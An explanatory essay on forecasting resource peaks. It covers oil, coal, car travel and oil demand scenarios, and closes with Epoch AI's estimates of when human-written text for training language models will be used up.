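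Petroleum engineers objected to how Simmons read the papers. Jarrell argued in *Another Day in the Desert* that Simmons had misunderstood reservoir engineering and mistaken common oilfield operations for signs of crisis. For example, companies routinely inject water to maintain a field's pressure and expect some of it to reach the wells eventually.

The papers were also a biased sample. Engineers usually write papers when they have a problem to analyse or a new remedy to report, and rarely about a well that behaves as planned. Suppose a tenth of wells have a serious problem, and engineers are ten times as likely to write about a problem well as about a normal one. Then 53 percent of the papers will concern problem wells. Reading 200 papers instead of 20 would reduce the random error in this percentage but would not correct the bias.

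Simmons could still learn facts about particular reservoirs from the papers, such as how unevenly Ghawar produces. To forecast national output from them, he would have needed to know how much of it came from the troubled areas and how often the remedies worked.

### Testing a forecast against the unseen share

A forecaster who cannot fix the records can still test how much their flaws affect the predicted peak. The forecaster varies the output of producers with missing or doubtful records within plausible limits, adds it to the reliable figures, and recalculates the peak each time. If the peak date barely changes, the forecast is still usable, but if it shifts by decades, the forecaster can give only a range of dates.

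Suppose that one producer supplies 20 percent of the total and reports that its output is growing by 6 percent a year, when it is actually growing by 1 percent. Everyone else's output is falling by 1 percent a year.

| | Output at the start | Reported output after ten years | True output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large producer | 20 | 36 | 22 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 108 | 94 |

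Reported output grows steadily, but true output peaked at the start. If one producer has a share s of the total and the rest declines at a rate d, the total grows only if that producer's output grows faster than d(1 − s)/s. Here the threshold is 4 percent a year, so the forecaster only needs to know whether the producer's true growth rate is above or below that.

Saudi Arabia supplied roughly an eighth of the world's conventional oil in 2005. By the same formula, its output would have had to fall by about 7 percent a year to cause a world peak by itself while output elsewhere grew by 1 percent a year.

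The limits should come from evidence outside the control of the producer whose records are in doubt. In the mid-1990s, FAO noticed that China's production and trade figures implied that people ate more fish than household surveys found. Catches per square kilometre in similar waters give another limit.

The official 1996 peak in the world's marine catch does badly on this test. The total for that year was only about 1.5 million tonnes above the total for 2018, and the revision of China's figures did not extend back to 1996. If China reported about as much in 1996 as in 1995, a 13 percent cut would remove roughly 1.3 million tonnes and make the 1996 and 2018 totals almost equal.

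The reconstructed catch falls much further from its peak, by 1.2 million tonnes a year, or about 17 million tonnes by 2010. But about 44 million tonnes of the reconstructed catch for 1996, a third of the total, is missing from the official figures. If the true missing catch in 1996 were only about 27 million tonnes, and the estimate for 2010 were correct, there would be no decline between those years.

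## Why a region can peak while the world does not

Even when the records are sound and a region's output has clearly peaked, a forecaster has to ask why it fell. Forecasting a world peak from a regional one also assumes that whatever ended growth in the region will eventually end it worldwide. Some causes of decline can do this, but others only move production elsewhere.

### Depletion and displacement

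*Depletion* reduces output when producers have extracted the oil or coal that was cheap to reach, and what remains costs more to extract or comes out more slowly. *Displacement* reduces output when users switch to cheaper imports or a substitute, even though plenty of the resource remains in the ground.

Imports can displace local output only if the region has an *open boundary*, which means that users inside it can buy from outside. If they can't, the boundary is *closed*. Ignoring changes in storage, the figures for any region must satisfy

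use = production + imports − exports

Production in a region that can import a resource can fall for decades while the region's use keeps growing. For the world as a whole, imports equal exports, so use equals production. When one region loses its market to imports, another gains it, so imports can't cause a world peak. Depletion can, because it may eventually affect every region.

The world can still replace one fuel with another. McCabe (1998), in *Energy Resources*, compared two simple models of the energy market. In the closed-market model, there is only one source of energy, and its price rises in the long run as extraction becomes more expensive. In the open-market model, several sources compete, and prices stay stable or fall. McCabe thought the United States and the world were both close to the open model, and he saw little reason to expect much higher prices over the next few decades.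 But the average price of Brent crude, the North Sea benchmark, rose from about $13 a barrel in 1998 to more than $110 in 2011. Competition between fuels evidently doesn't keep prices down during the years it takes to develop new supplies.

Whether a boundary is closed also depends on which resources the forecaster counts. A forecast of conventional oil alone has an open boundary, because refiners can buy shale oil instead.

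### The market behind the American peak

Alfred Cavallo, an energy consultant, argued in 2004 that Hubbert's American forecast had worked largely because of the market. He published a revised version of the argument, *Hubbert's model*, in two parts in *Oil & Gas Journal* in 2005. It lists five conditions that the method needs. The table uses Cavallo's evidence to compare how well the two markets met them.

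| Condition | United States before 1970 | World in the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that consumers can afford and producers profit from | State quotas kept prices well above costs, but oil remained affordable | OPEC tried to keep prices well above costs, and earlier price jumps had cut demand |
| Stable market rules | State agencies and the federal government settled disputes | Producers had no comparable way to settle disputes |
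| Exponential growth in demand | 4.7 percent a year in the 1950s, about 3.9 percent in the 1960s | About 1.2 percent a year from 1990 to 2002 |
| A belief that supply is unlimited, supported by imports | Imports met 21 percent of demand in 1970 | No imports |
| A reasonable estimate of easily extracted oil | Reliable public records | Doubtful official reserves, with credible public estimates only recently available |

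Fast growth in demand matters because it leaves little time for new technology or a change in government policy to make the forecast wrong. At 1.2 percent a year, demand takes 58 years to double. Cavallo thought output growing so slowly might plateau for decades, and a predicted peak year would then mean little.

American output could easily have peaked much earlier than it did. According to the second part of Cavallo's *Hubbert’s model*, output stayed below 7.1 million barrels a day from 1956 to 1961, while consumption rose from 8.8 to 10 million. In 1958 domestic output fell by 460,000 barrels a day and imports rose by 425,000. The country had enough oil, but companies could land foreign crude on the East Coast for 60 to 70 percent less than American crude cost, and they had begun to ignore voluntary limits on imports.

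In March 1959 the Eisenhower administration made the limits on oil imports compulsory, and domestic output started growing again. Cavallo argues that without the limits, American output would in effect have peaked in 1957, eight years before Hubbert's preferred date, even though the amount of oil in the ground would have been the same.

Cavallo also argues, less convincingly, that without imports American output might have peaked before 1966, because a shortage would have raised prices and cut demand. In the early 1960s imports supplied roughly 2 million barrels a day, while quotas kept 3.6 million barrels a day of well capacity idle. Some of that capacity lacked pipelines or storage, but producers could probably have used much of it to replace the imports. Ending imports would then have raised American output, at least for a while.

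His argument about the world depends more on what producers gain by holding oil back. An American company that did so in the 1960s would have lost sales to importers, so it had reason to keep producing. The last countries able to expand world output have no outside competitor, so as fields elsewhere decline, they can earn more by limiting output and letting the price rise. World output could then level off while a large stock of oil remains, at a date that depends on politics and on how that oil is distributed.

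This explains why the American peak was a poor guide to world output, but Cavallo's own forecast was not much better. He warned that transport bottlenecks and producers' own limits might soon cause a world peak, but output kept growing. He had assumed that a few countries would control the remaining growth. Instead, much of it came from American shale companies, which were too numerous for any one of them to raise the price by producing less.

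### Prices and quotas in the lower 48 states

In *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States*, Kaufmann and Cleveland (2001) tried to explain output from 1938 to 1991 using real oil prices, average production costs and state quotas rather than a bell curve. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, set the quotas, opening and closing wells to match supply with demand.

Their statistical method, an error correction model, assumes that output has a long-run relationship with these variables and gradually returns to it after a disturbance. In its simplest form,

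change in output = −a(q − q*) + short-run effects

where q is last year's output, q* is the level that prices, costs and quotas imply, and a is the share of the gap that closes each year. The model accounted for most of the variation in output. Kaufmann and Cleveland concluded that the accuracy of Hubbert's curve was fortuitous, since a different history of prices or quotas would have produced a different curve.

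However, one of their explanatory variables may itself measure depletion. Average production costs were lowest in the mid-1960s and rose sharply shortly before the 1970 peak. Brandt objects that depletion could have made output peak by raising these costs. In an earlier 1991 model, Kaufmann had kept the Hubbert curve to represent depletion and used prices and quotas only to explain departures from it. Replacing the curve with production costs improved the fit, but geology remained part of the explanation.

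Events after 1970 support Brandt's objection. Kaufmann reports in *Planning For the Peak* that real oil prices doubled and then tripled, and drilling doubled, yet output in the lower 48 states fell by nearly 20 percent. Weak demand for American oil can't explain a fall in output during a drilling boom. Most plausibly, depletion caused the decline, while prices and quotas helped determine the year it began.

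Kaufmann points out that high prices slowed the growth of oil consumption in the 1970s and 1980s, and that people who fitted Hubbert curves to world output mistook this slowdown for depletion.

The mistake is easy to reproduce with Hubbert linearisation, which reads the URR off a straight line through P/Q plotted against Q. Suppose that high prices hold output constant while cumulative output rises from Q1 to Q2. A line through the first and last points reaches zero at

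U = Q1 + Q2

This formula doesn't use the amount of oil in the ground. If the world produces 20 billion barrels a year for ten years, and cumulative output rises from 400 to 600 billion, the estimated URR is 1,000 billion barrels. The method then puts the peak at a cumulative output of 500 billion, in the middle of the flat decade, even if several trillion barrels remain.

### Pennsylvania anthracite

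Anthracite is a hard coal that burns with little smoke, and for decades it heated many homes in the eastern United States. Pennsylvania DEP's *Anthracite Coal Mining Activities 1870 to 2014* lists the state's output as 72 million tons in 1906 and 92 million in 1913. Output slipped to 88 million in 1916, then rose 15 percent in a year of wartime demand to its peak of 100 million in 1917. It declined into the Depression, recovered to 64 million in 1944, and was down to about 4 million by 1983.

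The U.S. Geological Survey has described Pennsylvania anthracite mining as a classic "discovery-to-depletion life cycle". But according to Deming, McCabe, who worked at the same agency, found that output closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve and declined because demand fell, not because the coal ran out. *Pennsylvania anthracite*, a conference paper, likewise attributes the decline to other fuels and to the economics of mining. It puts the remaining recoverable coal at eight billion tons, enough for 80 years at the 1917 rate.

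The paper argued for more mining, so its estimate of what companies could recover may be generous. "Mining economics" could also include some depletion, since miners tend to work the easiest seams first. Still, customers switched fuels while the country's energy use was rising, and a shortage alone would have raised the price of anthracite and encouraged more mining.

A bell curve fitted to this record halfway through the decline would probably have forecast anthracite output quite well, though for the wrong reason. Extending the result to other coal would have been a serious mistake, because total American coal output did not peak until 2008.

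### British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep increasing its coal output for long. Output had been about 84 million tons in 1861, and he put its growth at 3.5 percent a year. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that about 83 billion tons remained within 4,000 feet of the surface. Jevons calculated that at this growth rate Britain would need more than that in total by 1970.

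Jevons expected Britain's coal to become more expensive as mines got deeper, not to run out. He thought industry would then move to countries where coal was cheaper, above all the United States. He doubted that another fuel could replace coal, and he thought importing it on a large scale would cost far too much.

British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, after growing by an average of 2.4 percent a year since 1861. With Jevons's growth rate and Hull's stock, the logistic formula would have put the peak around 1960, at roughly 750 million tons a year. The actual peak came almost 50 years earlier and was less than half as high. Using the slower actual growth rate of 2.4 percent would have made the forecast peak even later. The stock limits how much coal a country can produce, but it doesn't guarantee demand for that coal.

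In 1913 about a third of British coal was exported or fuelled ships. After the First World War, foreign customers bought less and ships switched to oil. From the late 1950s, oil and then natural gas replaced coal in homes, factories and railways. Power stations kept burning coal but bought more of it from abroad, and by the early 2000s Britain imported more than it mined. The last deep mine closed in 2015 and the last coal-fired power station in 2024.

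Jevons was right that British coal would become expensive compared with coal from elsewhere, so depletion played a part. But miners have extracted only about a third of the coal Hull counted since 1861. Cheaper imports and other fuels, both of which Jevons had dismissed as remedies, took most of the remaining market. World coal output is now about seven times what it was in 1913.

Resilience's *The Peak in U.S. Coal Production, LNG Import Issues Key (excerpt)* (2004) cites British coal as one reason to think that a Hubbert curve might predict American coal output. The British example could support that only if the same mix of imports, substitutes and rising costs would also affect American mines.

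### Using prices to identify the cause

Displacement and depletion can produce the same curve, but they usually have different effects on prices and trade. If cheaper supplies are displacing local output, prices should be low or falling, and imports or the use of substitutes should be rising. If output keeps falling when prices are high and companies are trying to produce more, depletion is more likely to be the cause.

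| What happens while output falls | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap imports take a larger share | Displacement by imports | American oil in 1958 |
| Users move to another fuel although the resource remains plentiful | Displacement by a substitute | Pennsylvania anthracite after 1917 |
| Prices are high, but more drilling fails to restore output | Depletion | Oil in the lower 48 states after 1970 |
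| A legal limit keeps the price low, and users face shortages | Regulation | American natural gas in the early 1970s |
| The price jumps after a political crisis | Interrupted supply, then lower demand | World oil after 1979 |

North Sea oil in the 2000s is another case of depletion. The International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE) dates Britain's production peak to 1999. Output then fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million in 2008, while the average price of Brent rose from $18 to $97 a barrel. Britain imported more oil as its output fell, but those imports had also become five times as expensive, so they could hardly have been undercutting local producers.

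Taxes complicate this reading, because companies respond to what they keep after tax. Britain added a special charge on North Sea profits in 2002 and doubled it in 2006, which may have discouraged some drilling. Norway taxed oil profits at 78 percent throughout, and its output still halved between 2001 and 2012. Fields also take years to develop, so some of the decline in the early 2000s may reflect projects that companies cancelled in 1998, when oil cost $13 a barrel.

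Quotas can hide displacement altogether. Oil & Gas Journal's *The real oil problem* says that import controls and state production quotas kept the American oil price from collapsing until about 1970. The domestic price therefore made oil look scarcer than it was. To see this, a forecaster would have had to compare it with the foreign price and check how many wells were idle.

Price controls can also cause a regional peak. In the 1960s US federal regulators held the price of natural gas sold between states to less than a third of the price of oil with the same energy content. Cavallo argues that this encouraged consumption and gave companies little reason to look for more gas, which was also difficult to import. Gas output peaked soon after oil output, while prices were low and without a surge in cheap imports. Between 1973 and 1983 the price at the well rose nearly sixfold. Output fell at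 first, then stabilised as companies found more gas.

A region's production can also decline while prices are high because companies prefer to invest elsewhere. In the early 1980s, exploration and production cost at least 25 percent more in the United States than abroad. Given the drilling boom, investment elsewhere is unlikely to explain the whole American decline, but it would be hard to rule out in a region where drilling fell.

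A high world price for a resource does not necessarily indicate depletion, because a war or an agreement among producers can also raise it. After the Iranian Revolution disrupted supply in 1979, the price of oil reached about $50 a barrel in 1996 dollars. By 1983, world demand had fallen about 16 percent from its 1978 level. Because the world cannot import oil from elsewhere, the shortage raised the price and reduced use, but its cause was political, not geological.

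Even a correct diagnosis of depletion applies only to the oil that companies can extract with the methods available at the time. The lower 48 US states fit that diagnosis for decades after 1970, until shale drilling raised their output above its old peak.

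## Consumption peaks inferred from leading countries

A peak in demand differs from a peak in supply because the size of a resource stock does not determine how much coal people choose to burn or how far they choose to drive. Their consumption may stop growing because they have enough, because a substitute is cheaper or because a law discourages it, and the forecaster has to predict when that will happen.

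The usual method is to look at countries where it already has. Use per person rose with income there, levelled off and in some cases fell, so the forecaster expects poorer countries to do the same once they are as rich. World use is the sum over all countries:

world use = Σ (population × use per person)

A peak in the leading countries points to an early world peak only if use per person depends on income in much the same way everywhere, if later countries have technology at least as good, and if the countries still growing make up a small share of the total.

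Even if every country follows the same path, the delay can be long. A country with a quarter of the income that the leading countries had when their consumption peaked, growing at 4 percent a year, needs 35 years to catch up. If its population is also growing, its total use will peak even later. Newer technology can shorten the delay. For example, people whose first car is electric will never use as much petrol as drivers in the leading countries did.

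### Coal

American coal use peaked at about 1,020 million tonnes in 2007 and had fallen to 410 million by 2025. Use in Europe had been falling for much longer. After 2013, coal use also seemed to be declining in China, which burned about half of the world's coal. By official figures, Chinese use fell from 4.24 billion tonnes in 2013 to about 3.9 billion in 2016.

In *China's post-coal growth*, Qi, Stern and colleagues (2016) concluded that Chinese coal use had peaked. They attributed this to slower economic growth, a shift away from heavy industry, and policies on air pollution and clean energy. If they were right, a world peak was likely too. In 2018, the climate publication Carbon Brief ran a headline on that year's IEA outlook suggesting that global coal use might already have peaked. Evans lists that article in *IEA* (2026), along with others that made early peak claims.

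The Chinese figures were a weak basis for such a claim. In 2015 China's statisticians used an economic census to raise their estimate of coal use in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes, or 17 percent. That correction was larger than the decline in coal use from 2013 to 2016.

By 2022 Chinese coal use was back above its 2013 level. World use grew by 7.7 percent in 2021, partly as a rebound from the pandemic, and then by 4.4, 2.3 and 1.5 percent in the next three years, according to the IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2025* (2025). World use reached 8.79 billion tonnes in 2024. Growth in China, India, Indonesia and other emerging economies more than offset the declines in advanced ones, according to the agency's release *Global coal demand to remain on a plateau in 2025 and 2026* (2025).

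China burned 4.96 billion tonnes of coal in 2025, about 0.7 billion more than at its supposed peak. That difference is more than the United States and the European Union together are likely to burn in 2026.

Qi and colleagues were partly right about heavy industry, but falling demand from some industries was a poor guide to Chinese coal demand as a whole. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese steel and cement production peaked in 2020. But China's power stations kept burning more coal, and now use about a third of the world's total. Its chemical plants also turn growing amounts of coal into products that other countries make from oil or gas.

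The table shows how unequal the weights are. It uses the IEA's forecasts for 2026, with the shares calculated from them.

| | Coal use in 2026 (million tonnes) | Share of the world | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 5,000 | 56% | Up 1% |
| India | 1,353 | 15% | Up 4.2% |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 574 | 6% | Up |
| United States | About 380 | 4% | Down 7% |
| European Union | 276 | 3% | Down |
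| Japan | 161 | 2% | Down 1% |
| South Korea | 119 | 1% | Up 6% |
| World | 8,940 | 100% | Up 1.2% |

If the European Union cut its use by 6 percent from this level, it would save about 17 million tonnes, but China could cancel that saving by burning a third of a percent more.

In 2025 the usual trends in leading and following countries briefly reversed. American coal use rose by more than 9.5 percent, while China's was flat and India's fell by 1 percent. For the first time in 50 years, China and India both generated less electricity from coal than the year before. World coal use still rose by 0.3 percent, to 8.84 billion tonnes.

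The IEA had expected global coal use to fall slightly in 2026. It now forecasts a record, because the Middle East conflict has made natural gas scarce and expensive and a strong El Niño is raising demand for cooling while reducing hydropower (*Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict*, 2026). If the conflict eases, the agency expects use to fall by 0.4 percent in 2027, to 8.91 billion tonnes, still above the 2025 level. World coal use may well be near its peak, since growth has slowed and both causes of the 2026 increase are temporary, although it also looked near its peak between 2013 and 2018.

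### Car travel

Driving is a more direct test of whether people eventually have enough of something. In *Are We Reaching Peak Travel?*, Millard-Ball and Schipper (2011) studied passenger travel in the United States, Canada, Sweden, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia from the 1970s to about 2007. They broke down the energy used for travel into three factors: the distance people covered, the mix of cars, trains, buses and planes, and the energy each used per kilometre.

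Most of the growth in energy use came from people travelling farther. But in the early 2000s, travel stopped growing with income, and in several countries people began to drive less. Millard-Ball and Schipper suggested that, if this continued, emissions from travel could be lower in 2020 or 2030 than when they wrote. Their comparison was descriptive, so it couldn't show whether people had reached a lasting limit or were responding to something temporary, such as expensive fuel.

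Travel also levelled off at very different distances in these countries. Americans travelled about twice as far by car as people in most of the European countries, and the Japanese travelled less than the Europeans. Someone forecasting travel in India would therefore have to decide which of these countries India would come to resemble.

The American record since then is mixed. The table shows the Federal Highway Administration's totals for all motor vehicles, including trucks, divided by the population.

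| Year | Miles driven (trillion) | Miles per resident |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.96 | 10,100 |
| 2007 | 3.03 | 10,060 |
| 2013 | 2.99 | 9,450 |
| 2019 | 3.26 | 9,940 |
| 2024 | 3.28 | 9,640 |

Total driving passed its 2007 level in 2015, as the economy recovered from the recession and fuel became cheaper. Miles per resident have stayed below their 2004 level for twenty years, so Millard-Ball and Schipper may have been right that the average American's driving had stopped growing. But total driving still grew between 2007 and 2024, because the population rose by 13 percent while miles per resident fell by 4 percent.

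Total distance driven worldwide is hard to measure, but the number of cars has grown quickly. The world had almost 950 million passenger cars in 2015, roughly a fifth more than in 2010, according to the International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers. China's fleet of cars, buses and trucks roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2024, to about 350 million. Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth* (2026) quotes an IEA projection that India will add more than 12,000 cars a day over the next decade, or about 44 million.

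The eight countries had only about a tenth of the world's population in 2008. Even if driving had reached a permanent limit in all of them, that would have been weak evidence of when world driving would peak, because most people elsewhere didn't yet own a car.

### Oil

Forecasts of a peak in oil demand depend on falling use in rich countries and on electric vehicles, especially in China. According to the IEA's *Amid rising geopolitical strains, oil markets face new uncertainties* (2025), China accounted for 60 percent of the growth in world oil demand over the preceding decade. If Chinese demand stopped growing, world oil demand would lose its largest source of growth.

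In June 2025 the IEA forecast that Chinese oil use would peak in 2027, according to FMT's *IEA says oil demand to keep growing this decade* (2025). It expected China to use only slightly more oil in 2030 than in 2024. A year earlier it had forecast growth of around a million barrels a day over that period.

The IEA also raised its forecast of American demand in 2030 by 1.1 million barrels a day. It now expected cheaper petrol and had cut its forecast for electric vehicles' share of American car sales that year from 55 percent to 20 percent. The revisions for the world's two largest consumers almost cancelled out, so the world total could look stable even though both forecasts had changed greatly within a year.

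#### How the IEA's peak date has moved

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* presents scenarios, each showing what would happen under certain policies. Evans explains that the current-policies scenario includes only policies already in force or written into law, while the stated-policies scenario also includes firmly developed policies that are not yet in force. The 2026 edition adds an "additional response" case, in which the war leads governments to reduce their dependence on imported fuel.

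| Edition | Scenario | Peak in oil demand | Demand (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Stated policies | Mid-2030s | 103 at the peak |
| 2024 | Stated policies | Before 2030 | Just under 102 at the peak, 99 in 2035 |
| 2025 | Stated policies | About 2030 | 102 at the peak |
| 2025 | Current policies | None by 2050 | 105 in 2035, 113 in 2050 |
| 2026 | Stated policies | Before 2035 | Just over 101 in 2035 |
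| 2026 | Additional response | Before 2035 | 97 in 2035, 85 in 2050 |

The figures for the 2025 edition come from the IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* and Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026). The peak dates for 2026 are inferred by comparing that article's figures for demand in 2035, just over 101 or 97 million, with the IEA's figure of 102 million for 2025.

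The peak date in the stated-policies scenario moved several years earlier between 2022 and 2024, then slightly later in 2025. All three scenarios in the 2024 edition had shown a peak before 2030. The larger change in 2025 was the return of the current-policies scenario, which the IEA had last used in 2019. According to *IEA*, Carbon Brief's article on the 2025 edition, the agency restored the scenario after pressure from the Trump administration.

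Some reports treat the restored scenario as the IEA's own prediction. Baird Maritime's *OPEC sees no sign of peak in global oil demand* (2026) says the agency expects demand to reach 113 million barrels a day by mid-century, and contrasts this with an earlier forecast of a peak by 2029. The 113 million applies only if governments adopt no new policies, so much of the apparent change comes from the difference in assumptions.

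#### How much depends on developing countries and electric cars

In the 2026 stated-policies scenario, India's demand grows by 1.3 million barrels a day by 2035, about half of the increase across all emerging and developing economies. Together, these economies must therefore add about 2.6 million. World demand nevertheless falls by about 0.6 million, so demand elsewhere must fall by a little over 3 million. If growth in the developing economies were only about a quarter higher, it would cancel the world decline. (All these figures are rounded, so the true margin could be somewhat wider or narrower.)

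Mint also reports a world total of 106 million barrels a day in 2035 without naming the scenario. The figure is probably for current policies, since it is close to the 105 million in the previous edition. Mint reports that demand falls by 0.7 percent a year in advanced economies and grows by 3 percent in India, 2.8 percent in Africa and 1.4 percent in Southeast Asia. If these rates belong to the same scenario, world demand doesn't peak even though advanced economies use less oil every year.

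Forecast oil demand depends even more on electric vehicles than this margin suggests. The IEA's 2025 edition expected more than 840 million electric vehicles to displace 10 million barrels a day by 2035, mainly in Asia and Europe. If they displaced a fifth less, demand would be 2 million barrels a day higher, about three times the fall projected in the latest stated-policies scenario.

Forecasts of electric car sales have already changed by more than a fifth in some countries, including the United States. In 2024, the IEA expected nearly half of the cars sold worldwide in 2030 to be electric. A year later, it expected the share to pass half by 2035. Electric cars are much more widely adopted in China than in the United States, so neither country's experience shows how fast drivers in India or Africa will switch. In the IEA's 2025 stated-policies scenario, petrochemical plants and aircraft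 use more oil through 2050, regardless of how many drivers switch to electric cars.

#### Outlooks without a peak

OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, forecasts no peak in oil demand. In its 2026 outlook, demand rises from 105.1 million barrels a day in 2025 to 113.3 million in 2030, 121.7 million in 2040 and 124.1 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026) and S&P Global. OPEC raised its long-term forecast for the third year in a row.

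Energy Connects' *OPEC Sees No Peak Oil Demand as Energy Security Beats Climate* reports that India accounts for 8.1 million barrels a day of that growth, or more than two-fifths of it. India would add an average of about 320,000 barrels a day each year until 2050, whereas the IEA's stated-policies scenario implies about 130,000 a year until 2035.

Argus Media's *Opec sees oil demand rising to 123mn b/d by 2050* (2025) reports OPEC's objection that earlier peak forecasts underestimate growth in developing economies and exaggerate the speed of the energy transition. The coal record supports the objection about developing economies. Neither forecaster is neutral about policy, since OPEC's members benefit if investors and governments expect demand to keep growing, and most of the IEA's members import oil.

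The reference case in the EIA's 2023 *International Energy Outlook* likewise showed world use of liquid fuels still growing in 2050. It assumed no new laws, so its method is closer to that of the IEA's current-policies scenario than to that of its stated-policies one. The outlook also predates the war and the latest figures on Chinese car sales.

Some of the gap between OPEC's and the IEA's figures comes from different definitions. The IEA's annual outlook gives 102 million barrels a day for 2025, but its monthly figures, as reported by WAM, imply 105 million, almost the same as OPEC's. The difference is probably mostly biofuels, which the monthly figures include and the annual outlook's oil figures leave out. Comparing the annual outlook directly with OPEC's figures would therefore exaggerate the disagreement by about 3 million barrels a day.

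OPEC's forecast that oil demand will reach 113.3 million barrels a day by 2030 now looks hard to meet. In its monthly report, the IEA expects demand to fall to 102.3 million barrels a day in 2026 and recover to about 104.3 million in 2027. To meet OPEC's forecast, demand would then have to grow by 3 million barrels a day each year, about twice its usual pace in the 2010s.

If the IEA is right, 2025 will remain the record year for oil consumption until at least 2028. But the war disrupted supplies, so the drop in consumption is weak evidence that demand has fallen permanently. Petrochemical feedstocks account for almost 80 percent of the rebound the IEA expects in 2027. The agency expects road fuel use to recover much less because high prices are speeding up the switch to electric and more efficient cars, so that part of the fall may last.

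### Consumption that moves abroad

A country can also appear to use less of a resource in national statistics because it now imports goods it once made. *Territorial* accounts assign materials or emissions to the country where factories use or release them, while *consumption-based* accounts assign them to the country where people buy the finished goods.

For materials, the usual territorial measure is domestic material consumption:

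domestic material consumption = domestic extraction + weight of imports − weight of exports

This formula counts an imported car at the weight of the car. It leaves out the much heavier ore, coal and other materials that the manufacturer's suppliers used to make it. Wiedmann and colleagues (2015), in *The material footprint of nations*, added them:

material footprint = domestic extraction + raw materials used for imports − raw materials used for exports

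Suppose a country extracts 30 million tonnes of raw materials a year to make 10 million tonnes of goods, all for its own people. Its domestic material consumption and its footprint are both 30 million tonnes. If it then closes its mines and factories and buys the same goods from abroad, its domestic material consumption falls to 10 million tonnes, but its footprint stays at 30 million. The exporter's domestic material consumption rises by 20 million tonnes, the weight of the waste left there, so the world total doesn't change.

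Wiedmann and colleagues estimated the material footprints of 186 countries from 1990 to 2008 by tracing trade between industries. The raw materials used to produce internationally traded goods weighed about three times as much as the goods. On average, a country with a 10 percent larger economy had a footprint about 6 percent larger. The United Kingdom, Japan and several other rich economies had grown while holding domestic material consumption steady or reducing it, but their footprints had grown about as fast as their economies.

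Helm, Smale and Phillips (2007) found a similar contrast in British greenhouse gas emissions in *Too Good To Be True?*. Emissions had fallen 15 percent since 1990 by the territorial method that the United Nations climate treaty uses, but had risen 19 percent over roughly the same period when counted by consumption. The consumption figure was a rough estimate because Helm and his colleagues had to infer the emissions behind imports from limited data, but even a large error would still leave a rise.

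Britain could buy more of its manufactured goods from China, but not every country can move its factories to another. The last countries to industrialise would have to make goods with less material and energy, or buy fewer goods. Anyone who used the territorial figures to predict that other countries would follow Britain would have missed this obstacle.

British emissions did later fall by both measures. The government's estimates of the country's carbon footprint peaked in 2007, so moving production abroad doesn't explain all of the fall. It also explains little of the fall in American coal use, since American power stations burn most of that coal and the country imports little electricity. A forecaster should use consumption-based figures for goods that cross borders easily, such as steel, clothes and electronics.

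### When growth elsewhere outweighs the decline

Even if a leading bloc's decline is real by both measures, its effect on world consumption depends on the bloc's share of the total. The calculation used for the large producer with doubtful records also gives the growth elsewhere that would offset this decline, with the bloc now as the declining part.

If a bloc with 40 percent of world use cuts its use by 2 percent a year, the world total falls by 0.8 percent a year, provided use elsewhere stays the same. The other countries account for 60 percent, so they offset the cut if their use grows by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 percent a year. For oil, advanced economies account for roughly 45 percent of demand. If their demand falls by 0.7 percent a year, growth of just under 0.6 percent a year elsewhere is enough to prevent a world decline.

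The threshold also falls over time because the bloc's share shrinks. The table shows what happens if the bloc keeps cutting its use by 2 percent a year while use in the rest grows by 1 percent a year, a rate that is initially below the threshold.

| Years from the start | Leading bloc | Rest of the world | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 32.7 | 66.3 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 73.2 | 99.9 |
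| 30 | 21.8 | 80.9 | 102.7 |

World use falls for ten years. By then the threshold has dropped to just under 1 percent, so world use starts to rise again, and it passes its old high soon after year 20. A forecaster watching the decline could easily announce, wrongly, that the peak had passed. The first year would remain the peak only if growth in the rest of the world kept slowing and eventually stopped.

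## Forecasting the exhaustion of AI training data

Developers train language models to predict text, most of which people posted on the web. The supply of human-written text is limited and training sets have grown quickly, so forecasters have tried to estimate when developers will be using all of it. Among AI forecasts, this is the closest counterpart to a peak-oil forecast because it compares a stock with a growing rate of use.

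The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to be using all the high-quality text by about 2024. In a revised version with the same main title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

These are not peak dates. They mark the year in which a single training set becomes as large as the whole usable stock. Earlier training runs don't count against the stock, because a text is still there after a company has trained a model on it. If the largest training set has D tokens, the stock has S, and training sets grow g-fold each year, then

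years to full use = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

A token is a word or part of a word that a model processes as one unit. On average, a token is about 0.8 of an English word.

### From a sample of the web to a stock of text

In Epoch's 2024 estimate, Villalobos and colleagues started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive holds about 130 trillion tokens from 75 billion addresses but covers only part of the web, so they compared it with Google's index, the much larger set of pages that Google can search.

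To estimate the size of the index, they searched for 100 words, some common and some rare, and noted how many results Google reported. They also measured how often each word occurs in RefinedWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Suppose that a word occurs on 2 percent of pages in the collection and that Google reports 5 billion results for it. If the word is equally common in the index, the index holds

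5 billion / 0.02 = 250 billion pages

Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion, and a 95 percent interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the index was about four times as large as Common Crawl. They therefore estimated that the indexed web contained 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

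Villalobos and colleagues took their result counts from Google's API, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. With the search page's counts, their estimate would have been roughly half as large.

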